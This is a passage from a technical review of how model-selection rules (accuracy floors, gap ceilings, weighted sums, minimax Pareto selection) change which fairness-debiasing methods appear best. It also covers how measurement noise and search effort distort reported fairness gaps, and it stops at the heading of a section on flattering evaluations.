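The weight α runs from 0 to 1, and a point of accuracy is always worth α / (1 − α) points of fairness. At α = 0.5 the two count equally, and C and D tie at 87. The rule picks C for α between 0.5 and 0.6, B up to about 0.77, A up to about 0.89, and the vanilla model above that.

Cruz and colleagues point out that equal weights (α = 0.5) assume one unit of accuracy is worth exactly one unit of fairness. Changing the fairness measure can therefore change the trade-off even if α stays the same. For example, measuring two groups' gaps from their average instead of from each other halves the figures, so the same α puts half as much weight on fairness.

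Weighted sums also cannot select some models on the trade-off curve. Suppose B's gap were 11 points instead of 9. No other model would beat it on both measures, so it would still be on the curve. But moving from A to B would close 2 points of the gap per point of accuracy lost, while moving from B to C would close 2.5. Any weight on accuracy low enough to make B score better than A would make C score better still. Karl and colleagues give the general result that no set of weights can select a model where the curve bends inwards. A ceiling of 11 points on the gap would select this version of B.

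They also describe the Tchebycheff method, which avoids the problem. It multiplies each shortfall from the ideal point by a weight and picks the model whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. It can select any model on the curve, given the right weights. With equal weights and an ideal point of 84% accuracy and zero gap, it selects C from the original pool, because C's larger shortfall is 6 points, against 7 for D and 9 for B.

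*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) proves that for every fairness ceiling, a weighted penalty with suitable weights gives the same minimum, if the classifier may decide some cases at random. Choosing between A and C by lot for each applicant gives average results on the straight line between them, which fills in the inward bends. But Perrone and colleagues object that such a model could approve and reject the same loan applicant on different occasions. A developer who must choose one fixed model from a finite list can't rely on the equivalence.

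### Building the rule into the search

A developer can also apply a rule while training candidates, to use less computing on models the rule would reject. This works even without a debiasing method, because ordinary settings affect fairness. Perrone and colleagues found that changing a random forest's settings on a re-offending prediction task cut the gap from 13 points to 4 and lowered accuracy from 69% to 67%.

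Cruz and colleagues' method, Fairband, uses a weighted sum to decide which configurations to keep training. In its most exploratory round, it trains 81 random configurations on about 1.2% of the training data. It keeps the best-scoring third, trains those on three times as much data, and repeats until one configuration remains, trained on all the data. Further rounds start with fewer configurations and more data. The method assumes that a model with a good trade-off after a little training will still have one after more training.

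The user can fix α or let Fairband set it from the average fairness f̄ and average accuracy ā of the models so far, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

α = 0.5 × (f̄ − ā) + 0.5

If the models' average fairness is higher than their average accuracy, α rises above 0.5 and the search gives accuracy more weight. In the invented pool, average fairness is 0.917 and average accuracy is 0.778, so α is 0.57 and the rule picks C.

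Cruz and colleagues compared this version of Fairband with Hyperband, the same search without the fairness score, on four datasets. Fairness rose by 93% on average and predictive performance, measured as precision or the share of fraud caught depending on the task, fell by 7%. Performance fell by more than 5% on three of the four datasets, so a 95% floor on that measure would have ruled out the typical Fairband model on those three.

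On the bank's fraud data, roughly three quarters of Fairband's fairness gain over ordinary random search could be achieved by changing only the rule for choosing the final model. Random search followed by choosing the best-performing model gave a fairness score of 40.4 and caught 67.4% of fraud. Using α = 0.5 for the final choice raised fairness to 66.6 and lowered the share of fraud caught to 63.8%. Fairband reached 74.9 for fairness and caught 62.6% of fraud.

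Fair Bayesian Optimization, the method from Perrone and colleagues, builds in a ceiling. It fits two statistical models to the results so far, one to predict accuracy and one to predict the gap, and uses them to score each untried setting x:

score(x) = expected improvement in accuracy × Pr(gap(x) ≤ ε)

The search next trains the setting with the highest score. Until a model meets the ceiling, the search uses only the probability of meeting it, so it looks for any acceptable model before an accurate one. On Adult, with a 5-point ceiling, it found a good random forest five times faster than random search. Searches designed to map the whole trade-off curve found a better curve overall but worse models under the ceiling.

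This efficiency makes it harder to change the rule later. A search aimed at gaps below 5 points trains few good models with larger gaps, so applying an accuracy floor to its results could make the method look worse than it is. A search for the whole curve allows the rule to be chosen afterwards. *FairRF* (2026) tunes random forests and modifies their training data using an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters and recombines its best candidates. It returns a set of models rather than one, and leaves helping users understand that set to future work.

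Some researchers combine several rules. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) tunes models that score job applicants, using a weighted objective that covers prediction error and the difference between men's and women's score distributions, for several values of α. It then discards any result that another beats on both measures and any whose error exceeds a set tolerance. The labels are themselves biased, so a fairer model should disagree with them to some extent, and the tolerance limits how much.

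### Putting the worst-off group first

Every rule so far except highest accuracy can prefer a model that is worse for every group, because it counts a smaller gap as an improvement even when all groups lose. Minimax Pareto selection uses each group's own performance instead. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, first discard any model that another matches or beats for every group and beats for at least one. They call the remaining models free of unnecessary harm. From these, they take the model that is best for its worst-served group:

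maximise the lowest group accuracy(m), over models m that do no unnecessary harm

(They state the rule in terms of risk, the average loss for each group, so their version minimises the highest risk.)

The invented pool can show how this works if its two groups are equal in size and the gap is the difference in their accuracies:

| Model | Worse-served group | Better-served group | Another model at least as good for both? |
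|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 75% | 93% | no |
| A | 76.5% | 90.5% | no |
| B | **77.5%** | 86.5% | no |
| C | 77% | 83% | yes, B |
| D | 75.5% | 78.5% | yes, A, B and C |
| E | 60% | 60% | yes, all five |

The rule picks B. Model C, which is chosen under a 95% accuracy floor, is worse than B for both groups. C is on the trade-off curve between accuracy and the gap but not on the trade-off curve between the two groups, because its smaller gap comes entirely from levelling down.

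Martinez and colleagues note that, for two groups, choosing the smallest gap among models that do no unnecessary harm gives the same model as minimax selection. With three groups, the two rules can pick different models. Suppose one model has group accuracies of 75%, 80% and 90%, and another has 73%, 84% and 85%. The smallest-gap rule picks the second, whose best and worst groups differ by 12 points rather than 15. Minimax selection picks the first because its worst-served group has higher accuracy, 75% against 73%.

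If a policy demands exact equality, Martinez and colleagues would start from the minimax model and lower every other group's performance to match the worst-performing group's. They prove that no equal-risk classifier of the same type is better for any group. A policymaker could then see exactly how much performance each group would lose to make the groups equal.

*MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark for medical images, uses minimax Pareto selection to choose among training settings. It measures each group's performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The rule suits medicine because a missed diagnosis harms a patient even if the model performs well for others.

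The rule's main failing is that one group can determine which model is chosen. If that group's cases are hard for any model to predict, a tiny gain there outweighs a large loss elsewhere. In the pool, moving from A to B gains one point for the worse-served group, while the other group loses four points. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) compares alternatives that allow for such differences in difficulty. One of them, minimax regret, minimises the largest shortfall between any group's result and the best achievable for that group. If the best results in the pool stand in for the best achievable, the vanilla model and A tie, because each leaves one group 2.5 points short.

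*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) keeps the first step of Martinez and colleagues' rule, which considers only models where no group can gain unless another loses. It changes the second step, picking the model with the smallest value of a chosen fairness gap. In the paper's experiments, the gap varied among these models for every dataset and measure, so the choice between them mattered. This lets researchers keep using a gap without rewarding levelling down, but it requires reliable performance figures for every group.

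The table lists what each rule picks from the invented pool:

| Rule | Free parameter | Model picked | Situation it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | none | vanilla | setting a baseline or breaking ties |
| Smallest gap, no floor | none | E | testing how far a method can close the gap |
| Accuracy floor | floor share | C at 95% | a contract or safety need sets minimum accuracy |
| Gap ceiling | largest gap allowed | B at 10 points, D at 5 | a law or policy limits the gap |
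| Distance to the optimum | ideal point and scales | B from 100%, C from 84% | comparing methods when nobody has set a limit |
| Harmonic mean | none | C | a quick comparison on balanced data |
| Weighted sum | weight α | C or D at 0.5, B at 0.7 | someone can state what a point of accuracy is worth |
| Minimax Pareto | measure of each group's performance | B | errors harm people directly, as in medicine |

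## Experiments in which the rule changed the ranking

The rules in the last table selected five different models from one invented pool. A researcher can test whether the selections differ as much for real debiasing methods by training the candidates once and then changing only the rule.

### Seven rules applied to the same models

Han and colleagues ran this test on Bias in Bios, which has 28 professions and four groups defined by gender and wealth of home country. They used publicly available trained models, so every rule was applied to the same candidates. The four methods were INLP and three adversarial methods. ADV trains the classifier against one model that predicts people's groups, DADV against several that must differ from one another, and A-ADV against one that also takes the true profession as input.

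The vanilla model scores about 82 for accuracy and 58 for fairness (100 means no gap). Han and colleagues applied seven rules to the development data and scored each chosen model on the test data by its distance from perfect accuracy and perfect fairness. Smaller is better, and bold marks the winner under each rule:

| Selection rule | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance to the optimum | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
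| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest accuracy, fairness at least 5 points above vanilla | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | **39.5** |
| Highest accuracy, fairness at least 10 points above vanilla | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | **39.0** |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness, at most 5 points of accuracy lost | 41.9 | 41.2 | **40.4** | 43.8 |
| Highest fairness, at most 10 points of accuracy lost | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |

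Every method wins under at least one rule. The last two rows use accuracy floors of 77% and 72%. The 77% floor is about 94% of vanilla accuracy, close to the common 95% floor. A-ADV wins under three of the other rules but comes last under both floors.

INLP's results show how a selection rule can change a method's ranking when there are few candidate models. Only three INLP models appear in the table, and four of the seven rules select the same one, which has 81.4% accuracy and a fairness score of 62.4 on the test data. On the development data used for selection, its fairness score is only 54.4, far below the minimum of 63 that Han and colleagues set for a 5-point improvement. Applying that minimum therefore leads to the selection of a much less accurate model, at 53.8%, and INLP drops to last place.

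INLP's win under the highest-accuracy rule is weak evidence for the method. The four selected models are between 81.3% and 81.5% accurate, so they are all close to the vanilla model. INLP comes first because its selected model is slightly fairer than the other three, which score between 58.6 and 59.5 for fairness. A-ADV wins under distance to the optimum, but its selected model is only 69.7% accurate, about 12 points below the vanilla model, so it meets neither accuracy floor.

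### The scoring measure matters too

ADV's win under the 10-point allowance depends on how Han and colleagues scored the selected models. These are the test results behind that row, with the standard deviation between training runs:

| Method | Accuracy | Fairness | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 81.4 ± 0.0 | 62.4 ± 0.0 | 41.9 |
| ADV | 79.1 ± 1.1 | 64.5 ± 1.3 | **41.2** |
| DADV | 74.2 ± 3.2 | **67.0 ± 2.4** | 41.9 |
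| A-ADV | 74.9 ± 5.1 | 65.4 ± 6.9 | 42.8 |

The accuracy-floor rule selects for fairness, and on fairness DADV ranks first, A-ADV second and ADV third. On distance, ADV ranks first because it is almost five points more accurate than DADV, and A-ADV ranks last. A paper that used the accuracy-floor rule and compared only the fairness gaps would therefore report DADV as the best method.

Loosening the floor from 5 points to 10 makes DADV's distance worse, from 40.4 to 41.9. The rule worked as intended on the development data, where the looser floor raised DADV's fairness by 6.8 points and lowered its accuracy by 6.2. On the test data, accuracy fell by the same amount, but fairness rose by only about 2 points.

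The experiment also suggests, as a rough comparison, that knowing the selection rule could sometimes help predict a score more than knowing the method. Under the 10-point allowance, the best and worst methods are 1.6 points apart, while selecting A-ADV by distance instead of by that floor improves its score by 5.9 points.

Some of the changes in rank are much better supported than others. ADV's lead of 0.7 under the 10-point allowance is small compared with the variation between runs, and another set of runs might well reverse it. INLP's fall from first place to last is harder to attribute to chance, because its distance rises by more than 10 points. A-ADV's fall when the rule ignores accuracy is also harder to attribute to chance. All the results come from one dataset and one fairness measure, so they show that the selection rule can change which method ranks first, but not how often this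 happens. Han and colleagues propose avoiding the choice of rule by scoring each method's whole trade-off curve.

### Separating re-selection from debiasing

Donini and colleagues asked a narrower question: how much fairer does an ordinary classifier become if a developer merely selects it differently? They tuned support vector machines for accuracy alone and then with their 90% accuracy floor, and compared both with their own method, which adds a fairness constraint to training. The table gives accuracy and the equal opportunity gap for the linear versions, which did not use the protected attribute as an input:

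| Dataset | Selected for accuracy | Selected with a 90% floor | Fairness constraint and 90% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia (heart records) | 75%, 11 points | 71%, 10 points | 75%, 5 points |
| COMPAS | 73%, 13 points | 72%, 12 points | 73%, 7 points |
| Adult | 78%, 10 points | 78%, 9 points | 75%, 1 point |
| German (credit records) | 71%, 16 points | 69%, 11 points | 69%, 6 points |
| Drug (drug use) | 79%, 25 points | 79%, 25 points | 79%, 10 points |

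This design separates the part of a reported gain that comes from re-selection from the part that comes from the constraint. Without the middle column, a reader would credit the constraint with the whole gain. On COMPAS, the full procedure narrows the gap by six points, and re-selection alone accounts for one of them. On Drug, re-selection contributes nothing to a 15-point improvement. On German, it contributes half, but that share is very uncertain because the gap after re-selection has a standard deviation of 10 points.

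Re-selection was also a poor trade-off on Arrhythmia, where it lowered accuracy by four points and the gap by only one. The accuracy-floor rule permits this because it ignores differences in accuracy above the floor.

It helped somewhat more when the classifiers could draw curved boundaries and used the protected attribute. On Drug the gap fell from 45 points to 38, and on Adult from 18 to 14. The constrained method still did far better, with gaps of 7 points on Drug and 1 point on Adult.

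The linear result on Adult needs some caution because the constrained model is 75% accurate, while always predicting the lower income class is 75.2% accurate. A model that hardly ever predicts a high income would have low true positive rates for both women and men, and so a small gap. The 90% floor would not rule out such a model, since 90% of 78% is only about 70%. The curved version is more convincing because it has a 1-point gap and 81% accuracy.

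Donini and colleagues' choice of datasets also makes re-selection look weaker than it may be in general. They kept only datasets on which the re-selected support vector machine still had a gap above 10 points, which excluded several common datasets and would have excluded any on which re-selection had closed the gap. The candidates were also limited, with the linear pool consisting of 30 values of a single setting. Perrone and colleagues achieved a large reduction by changing a random forest's ordinary settings, which suggests that re-selection can do more with a richer pool.

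### A rule that tests for harm

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, a larger comparison from February 2026, covers 13 methods and seven image datasets. It applies a two-stage selection rule to the vanilla model as well as to the methods compared with it.

The first stage chooses the vanilla model. The ideal point is the best accuracy that any ordinarily trained candidate reaches for each group, and the rule takes the candidate closest to it. The second stage sorts each method's candidates by what happens to the two groups relative to that baseline:

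1. If any candidate improves accuracy for both groups, the rule takes the one with the smallest accuracy gap.
2. Otherwise, it looks for candidates that help the disadvantaged group and harm the advantaged one, and again takes the smallest gap.
3. If there are none of those either, it considers candidates that harm both groups and takes the one closest to the baseline.

The rule never selects a candidate that helps the advantaged group and harms the disadvantaged one.

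The third step prevents the rule from selecting a method that makes everyone equally badly off, which a gap ceiling would allow. The second step is much less protective. In the invented pool, the vanilla model is 75% accurate for the worse-served group and 93% for the other. Models A to D all help the worse-served group and harm the other, so the rule picks D, which has the smallest gap. Compared with the vanilla model, D is half a point more accurate for the worse-served group and 14.5 points less accurate for the other. A 95% accuracy floor rules out D, so C is selected instead. The result is therefore "without harm" only when the rule finds a candidate in the first step.

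A gap-based rule would often reject RandAugment, the benchmark's most successful method. RandAugment trains a model on randomly altered copies of its images and was not designed to reduce bias. On all seven datasets, the selected RandAugment model passed the first step on both validation and test data, but its average test gap was larger than the vanilla model's on five of them. On FairFace, for example, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 68.4%, and the accuracy of the worse-served group from 66.3% to 67.7%, while the gap grew from 0.9 points to 1.4. Ranking by the gap alone would favor the vanilla model there, although RandAugment was more accurate for both groups.

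### The same methods under two rules

For three of the methods, the benchmark also reports results when the model is selected by highest accuracy instead of the two-stage rule. The table shows the results for the vanilla model and Group DRO, the method that focuses on the worst-served group. Gaps are in points of test accuracy, or of test AUC for the two skin-disease datasets (HAM10000 and Fitz17k). Bold marks the smaller gap under each rule.

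| Dataset | Highest accuracy: vanilla | Group DRO | Two-stage rule: vanilla | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 6.90 | **6.32** | 6.76 | **6.31** |
| UTKFace | 2.58 | **2.18** | **2.26** | 2.44 |
| FairFace | **0.87** | 1.64 | 0.87 | **0.60** |
| Facet | 4.89 | **4.09** | 4.31 | **4.08** |
| HAM10000 | 5.30 | **4.33** | **4.11** | 4.98 |
| Fitz17k | **3.01** | 3.55 | 2.92 | **1.92** |
| Waterbirds | **2.87** | 4.05 | 2.87 | **2.02** |
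| Average | 3.77 | 3.74 | 3.44 | 3.19 |

The order changes on five of the seven datasets. But each result averages only five runs, and under the two-stage rule none of those five differences exceeds the standard deviation of the vanilla model's gap. The table is therefore better evidence that the two approaches are hard to tell apart than that the rule identifies the better one.

Selecting two methods by different rules can exaggerate a gain. Suppose a researcher selected Group DRO with the fairness-aware two-stage rule but selected the vanilla model for accuracy, as ordinary practice would suggest. The average gap would be 3.77 points for the vanilla model and 3.19 for Group DRO, an apparent gain of 0.58. But selecting the vanilla model with the two-stage rule lowers its gap to 3.44, so the difference in rules accounts for 0.33 of those points. Group DRO's gain is only 0.25 when both models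 are selected with the two-stage rule, and it almost disappears when both are selected for highest accuracy.

A rule that considers fairness can also choose a less fair model. On HAM10000, switching from selection by highest accuracy to the two-stage rule increased Group DRO's test gap from 4.33 points to 4.98. It also lowered overall AUC from 89.0% to 87.7% and the worse-served group's AUC from 85.2% to 84.0%. Models are selected on validation data, and the benchmark's results often differed on test data. For the 12 methods with results on all seven datasets, the selected model was in the same category of benefit or harm on both validation and test data in 46 of 84 cases. DFR, which retrains the last layer of a finished model, improved results for both groups on all seven validation sets but on only two test sets.

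In the benchmark, many debiasing methods didn't reliably beat a well-tuned vanilla model. The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates a model's parameters during training, had a large effect, changing results more than batch size or model size did in 23 of 35 combinations of dataset and measure. A study that uses the same optimiser for every method may therefore favour some methods before anyone applies a selection rule.

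### When every method gets the same freedom to tune

A selection rule can choose only from trained models. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested how much the ranking depends on how those models are trained. They started from FFB, a benchmark that used one combination of ordinary training settings for each dataset. In FFB, the best method overall was HSIC, which penalises statistical dependence between a model's output and people's groups. They kept FFB's seven methods and seven tabular datasets, and trained the models under seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and network size.

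On Adult, HSIC had the best trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity under FFB's original settings. Under other settings, DiffDP and PRemover, which add different penalties, did as well or better. With a large batch and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well failed to train properly. AdvDebias and LAFTR, two adversarial methods that had been unremarkable, produced good fairness scores under those conditions. A team that has to train quickly might reasonably choose one of these two, even though it would rank low in the standard benchmark.

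The results also varied between datasets, which an average would not show. HSIC was not clearly the best on COMPAS or German, which are small and need small batches. It estimates dependence by comparing pairs of examples within a batch, so a small batch leaves it fewer pairs to compare. LAFTR usually did badly but was competitive on COMPAS. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that this may be due to how FFB encodes categories, which gives most datasets a very large number of input columns. COMPAS has the fewest.

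When all the runs were pooled into one trade-off curve for each method, several methods had similar curves on almost every dataset. DiffDP, PRemover and HSIC were all strong on Adult, and all seven methods were competitive on German. Much of HSIC's apparent lead had come from a choice of training settings that happened to suit it.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule, because Ganesh and colleagues compare whole curves instead of selected models. It is still relevant because applying a rule produces a winner even when the curves nearly coincide. The winner may then depend on which method happened to have a candidate just above the floor, as with the invented methods whose ranking changed between floors of 98% and 95%. A large lead that remains after tuning is better evidence for a method than a narrow lead.

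When accuracy and fairness don't separate the methods, a developer can choose on other grounds, such as training time. On KDD Census, a large income dataset, DiffDP took 6 minutes 50 seconds to train, almost the same as the vanilla model, while HSIC took just over 10 minutes. Ganesh and colleagues also measured the share of people who receive different predictions from models with similar accuracy. On Adult, it was 17% for ordinary training, 28% for HSIC, 30% for DiffDP and 47% for AdvDebias. This share matters to someone whose loan depends on the prediction, but neither an accuracy floor nor a fairness gap measures it.

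The study covers only methods that act during training, with just three trade-off settings for each. Three points make a rough curve, so a finer search could still separate some methods or bring others closer together.

### Comparing methods at equal fairness

A comparison can also go wrong when methods start from different underlying models or stop at different levels of fairness. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that both errors had made postprocessing, a simple method Hardt helped propose in 2016, look worse than it is.

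Postprocessing works with a model that gives each person a score, such as an estimated probability of repaying. It leaves the scores alone and sets a separate cut-off for each group. With t₁ and t₂ for the cut-offs and r for the largest gap allowed, it solves

minimise error(t₁, t₂), subject to true-positive-rate gap ≤ r and false-positive-rate gap ≤ r

Researchers usually apply postprocessing with r = 0, which requires exact equality, while many rival methods leave some gap. Suppose postprocessing gives 77% accuracy with no gap, and a rival gives 80% with a gap of 5 points. Neither is better on both measures. If postprocessing with r = 5 points reached 81%, it would be more accurate than the rival at the same level of fairness, but the original comparison would not have shown this.

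Differences between underlying models cause the other error. If the rival uses gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and postprocessing starts from a weaker linear model, the rival may win only because gradient boosting predicts better. Cruz and Hardt deal with this by "unprocessing" the rival. They take its scores and choose each group's cut-off to minimise error, with no limit on the gap. This gives the most accurate classifier obtainable from those scores, which they can compare directly with other unrestricted models.

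The reason this works is easiest to see with accurate scores. If people with score s repay with probability s in both groups, approving one of them wrongly has an expected cost of (1 − s) × c₁, where c₁ is the cost of a false positive. Rejecting one wrongly has an expected cost of s × c₂, where c₂ is the cost of a false negative. Approval is therefore cheaper when

s ≥ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

That cut-off is the same for every group, and it is 0.5 when false positives and false negatives count equally. Ordinary training tends to produce scores of this kind, so unprocessing hardly changes a vanilla model. It changes a debiased model much more, because it removes the adjustments that had made the model's decisions fairer.

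The main experiment used five large datasets from the US census, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million people and four racial groups. For every dataset, Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. They unprocessed all of them and picked the most accurate one on validation data, ignoring fairness. Then they postprocessed that model at every allowed gap, in steps of one percentage point, and compared the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on test data.

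On every dataset, the postprocessed model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of statistical error. Further tests with two racial groups and with a medical survey gave the same result, for a total of 11,000 models. This is consistent with earlier theory, which holds that if a model's scores are close to the best possible, postprocessing them is close to the best way of equalising error rates. Artificial counterexamples exist, but none appeared in these experiments.

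On three of the five census datasets, a fairness method produced the most accurate unprocessed model. Cruz and Hardt attribute this to the method's better scores, which could be used to build either a fair classifier or an unrestricted one. If a paper had reported only the final gap, its readers would have mistaken better prediction for better debiasing.

If this result holds for a given task, the selection rule matters much less for ranking methods. One curve is at least as good as the others everywhere, so changing the floor or ceiling only moves the selected point along that curve. Han and colleagues' adversarial methods behaved quite differently, but those experiments used text, and Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data. The medical survey, with about 49,000 people, also gave much less precise results than the census data.

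Postprocessing also treats people differently depending on their group, which may be illegal. A lender that can't use separate cut-offs still has to choose among the other methods, whose curves may cross.

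## Measurement noise, search effort and selective choice

A selection rule compares measured accuracies and fairness gaps, which would both differ on another sample of people. When a group has few cases, this sampling error can be larger than the differences between candidates, so the rule may pick a model that looks fair only by chance.

### The standard error of a gap

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured figure and the value that an unlimited number of cases would give. For true positive rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ actual positives, the standard error of their difference is

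SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With 200 positives in one group, 1,000 in the other and true positive rates near 80% in both, the standard error of the gap is √(0.0008 + 0.00016) = 0.031, or about 3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, in each direction. A measured gap of 5 points is therefore compatible with true gaps ranging from 11 points in the same direction to 1 point in the opposite direction.

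The smaller group contributes five sixths of the variance here, so collecting more data on the larger group would hardly help. Even with unlimited cases from the larger group, the standard error would fall only to 2.8 points.

### Why the smallest measured gap is too small

Suppose a debiasing method produces 30 candidates that all have a true gap of 5 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 3.1 points. Each candidate has about a 7% chance of a measured gap below 1 point. If the errors are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the 30 measures below 1 point, and the smallest measured gap is typically about 0.3 points. The rule selects the candidate with the smallest measured gap, but that candidate's gap on new data will average about 5 points.

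In practice the errors are correlated, which makes the problem less severe. A developer measures all 30 candidates on the same validation data, and models with similar trade-off settings make mostly the same predictions. An unusual sample therefore moves all the gaps up or down together, without favoring any candidate. If the correlation between errors is 0.9, the part that differs between candidates has a standard deviation of about 1 point, and the smallest gap typically measures about 3 points instead of 0.3. That is still 2 points too small, and the shared error can still make the whole pool look fairer or less fair than it is.

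### Why small groups make gaps look too large

A second bias works in the opposite direction. An absolute gap can't be negative, so random errors of either sign count as unfairness. If two groups have identical true positive rates and the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points, the measured gap averages about 2.5 points.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the largest rate minus the smallest. In their simulations, all six came out too large on average. For the variance between groups, they give the exact relationship:

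expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance

If a classifier's true accuracy is 80% in every group and each group has 50 people, sampling alone produces a standard deviation of 5.7 points between the groups' measured accuracies.

This bias probably affects the UTKFace results in the FairDRO paper. Every gap reported there is a multiple of 1/12 of a point. Averaging over three age bands and four runs would produce such multiples if the test set had 100 photographs for each combination of age band and ethnic group. Each accuracy would then have a standard error of about 4 points, and a model that was equally accurate for all four ethnic groups would still show a gap of about 8 points. FairDRO's 14.25 points and the vanilla model's 19.42 therefore probably overstate the true gaps. The ranking may still be right, since the same photographs inflate every model's gap.

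The bootstrap is a common way to put an interval around such a figure. It repeatedly draws new samples from the test data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the figure each time. Lum and colleagues show that this makes the bias worse, because each redraw adds a second layer of sampling noise. They simulated 100 groups of 50 people with no true differences, and none of the 1,000 nominally 95% intervals contained the true variance of zero. Their "double-corrected" estimate subtracts both layers of noise, and its intervals contained the true value 99.7% of the time.

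The correction changed the conclusion on Adult. For a model with 87.3% accuracy, the ordinary intervals indicated real differences in true positive rates between racial groups and between age groups, while the corrected intervals included zero. The model may still be unfair, because the smallest racial group made up only 0.9% of the test data, about 130 people, and only some of them had high incomes, so the analysis could have missed a substantial gap.

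The two biases won't necessarily cancel out, because one grows as groups get smaller or more numerous and the other grows with the number of candidates.

### The accuracy floor is noisy too

In the invented pool from earlier sections, model C has 80% accuracy and clears the 95% floor of 79.8% by 0.2 points. With 1,000 validation cases, its accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If C's true accuracy is 80% and the floor stays fixed, C would fall below it in about 44% of such samples. In those samples, the rule would usually pick B, and the reported gap would be 9 points instead of 6.

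The Rényi model in FairDRO's Adult table has an accuracy of 77.09%, below the 77.85% required by the 95% floor. The shortfall is more than three times the standard deviation between runs (0.21 points). Jung and colleagues state the rule and say that they evaluated models on separate test sets, but they don't say which data they applied the rule to. The model should have failed if they applied it to the published test averages, but it may have passed on validation data and then done worse on the test data.

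Such misses were common in another experiment on Adult. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access*, considered only models whose validation accuracy fell within a narrow band, such as 84% to 84.5%, and chose the fairest. They tested four bands and three fairness measures with ARL, a training method that gives more weight to examples the model predicts poorly. In 8 of the 12 combinations, average test accuracy was below the bottom of the band. This never happened when they selected for accuracy instead. The fairest model was probably often near the bottom of its band, so a small drop in accuracy on new data was enough to take it below.

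### How search effort changes the result

The more candidates a researcher trains, the more chances there are for one to look fair by luck. With the same true gap of 5 points and independent errors, the typical smallest measured gap falls quickly:

| Candidates | Typical smallest measured gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points |
| 30 | 0.3 points |
| 100 | 0.1 points |

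A researcher who tried 100 settings for a new method and five for its rival could report a gap of 0.1 points for the new method and 1.7 for the rival, even if the two are equally unfair. Measuring the selected models on fresh data would remove this advantage.

Jung and colleagues say that they searched each method's settings fairly in terms of computing budget. An equal budget prevents the most obvious favouritism, but it doesn't give every method the same chance. A method that takes twice as long to train gets half as many candidates. Two of the rival methods, EGR and PL, also have two settings to search, so 25 runs would cover only five values of each, compared with 25 values of FairDRO's single setting.

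Giving each method the same number of candidates also favours methods with unstable results. Suppose two methods produce candidates that all have a true gap of 5 points, with independent measurement errors whose standard deviation is 1 point for the first method and 3 points for the second. The smallest measured gap among 30 candidates will typically be about 3 points for the first method and close to zero for the second.

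A longer search can also find models that really are fairer, so the developer needs to know when to stop. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, study a developer who retrains a model with different random seeds, keeps the versions that meet an accuracy threshold and deploys the one with the smallest measured disparity. The developer sets a cost c for training one more model and a value b for each point of disparity removed. The search can stop when

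expected reduction in true disparity from one more model ≤ c / b

If another model costs $200 and the developer values a one-point reduction at $10,000, the developer can stop searching once the expected reduction from another model is 0.02 points or less. The developer can't observe this expected reduction, so Hays and colleagues calculate an upper limit for it that holds with high probability, even if the developer uses the results so far to decide when to stop. A firm could show this limit to a court as evidence that it had searched enough.

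In experiments on public credit and housing data, the gain from each new model had fallen to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models. In several cases, the gains were tiny after fewer than 10. These results come from repeating one randomised training procedure, so they don't rule out larger gains from new data, different inputs or a debiasing method.

### Seeds and data splits

Researchers often repeat training with several random seeds and report the standard deviation. On Adult, FairDRO's gap is 0.56 points smaller than PL's, with a standard error of about 0.27 points based on the variation over four seeds. On COMPAS, FairDRO leads LBC by 0.83 points with a standard error of about 0.73, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

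These figures cover only training randomness. On COMPAS, the vanilla model's gap is 14.51 points with a standard deviation of 0.00 across the four seeds, probably because every run used the same data split and reached nearly the same model. The gap would still change with a different sample of defendants. If the test set held a fifth of the dataset, the gap's standard error would be about 3 points.

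Changing how the data are split shows more of the uncertainty in the results. In the experiments that Agrawal and colleagues repeated over 100 splits, the uncertainty in fairness was usually about ten times that in accuracy. An improvement in fairness on one split could disappear on another. They also tested weaker versions of each debiasing method, and in 12 of 27 combinations of task and method, a weaker version produced fairer classifiers on new data than the full method did. Simulations with 20,000 cases confirmed that the fairness measure became noisier as one group became rarer.

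Averaging over several splits doesn't fully solve the problem. *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2023) repeated ten-fold cross-validation on the German credit data 10,000 times, dividing the data into different folds each time. The ten-fold averages still varied between repetitions, more so for equal opportunity than for accuracy.

The ten results within one cross-validation are also not independent, because their training sets overlap. Barrainkua and colleagues allow for this by dividing the pooled counts in the confusion table by 1 + (K − 1)ρ, where K is the number of folds and ρ is the correlation between the folds' results. With ten folds and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 predictions count as about 526 independent ones.

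### Choosing a flattering evaluation

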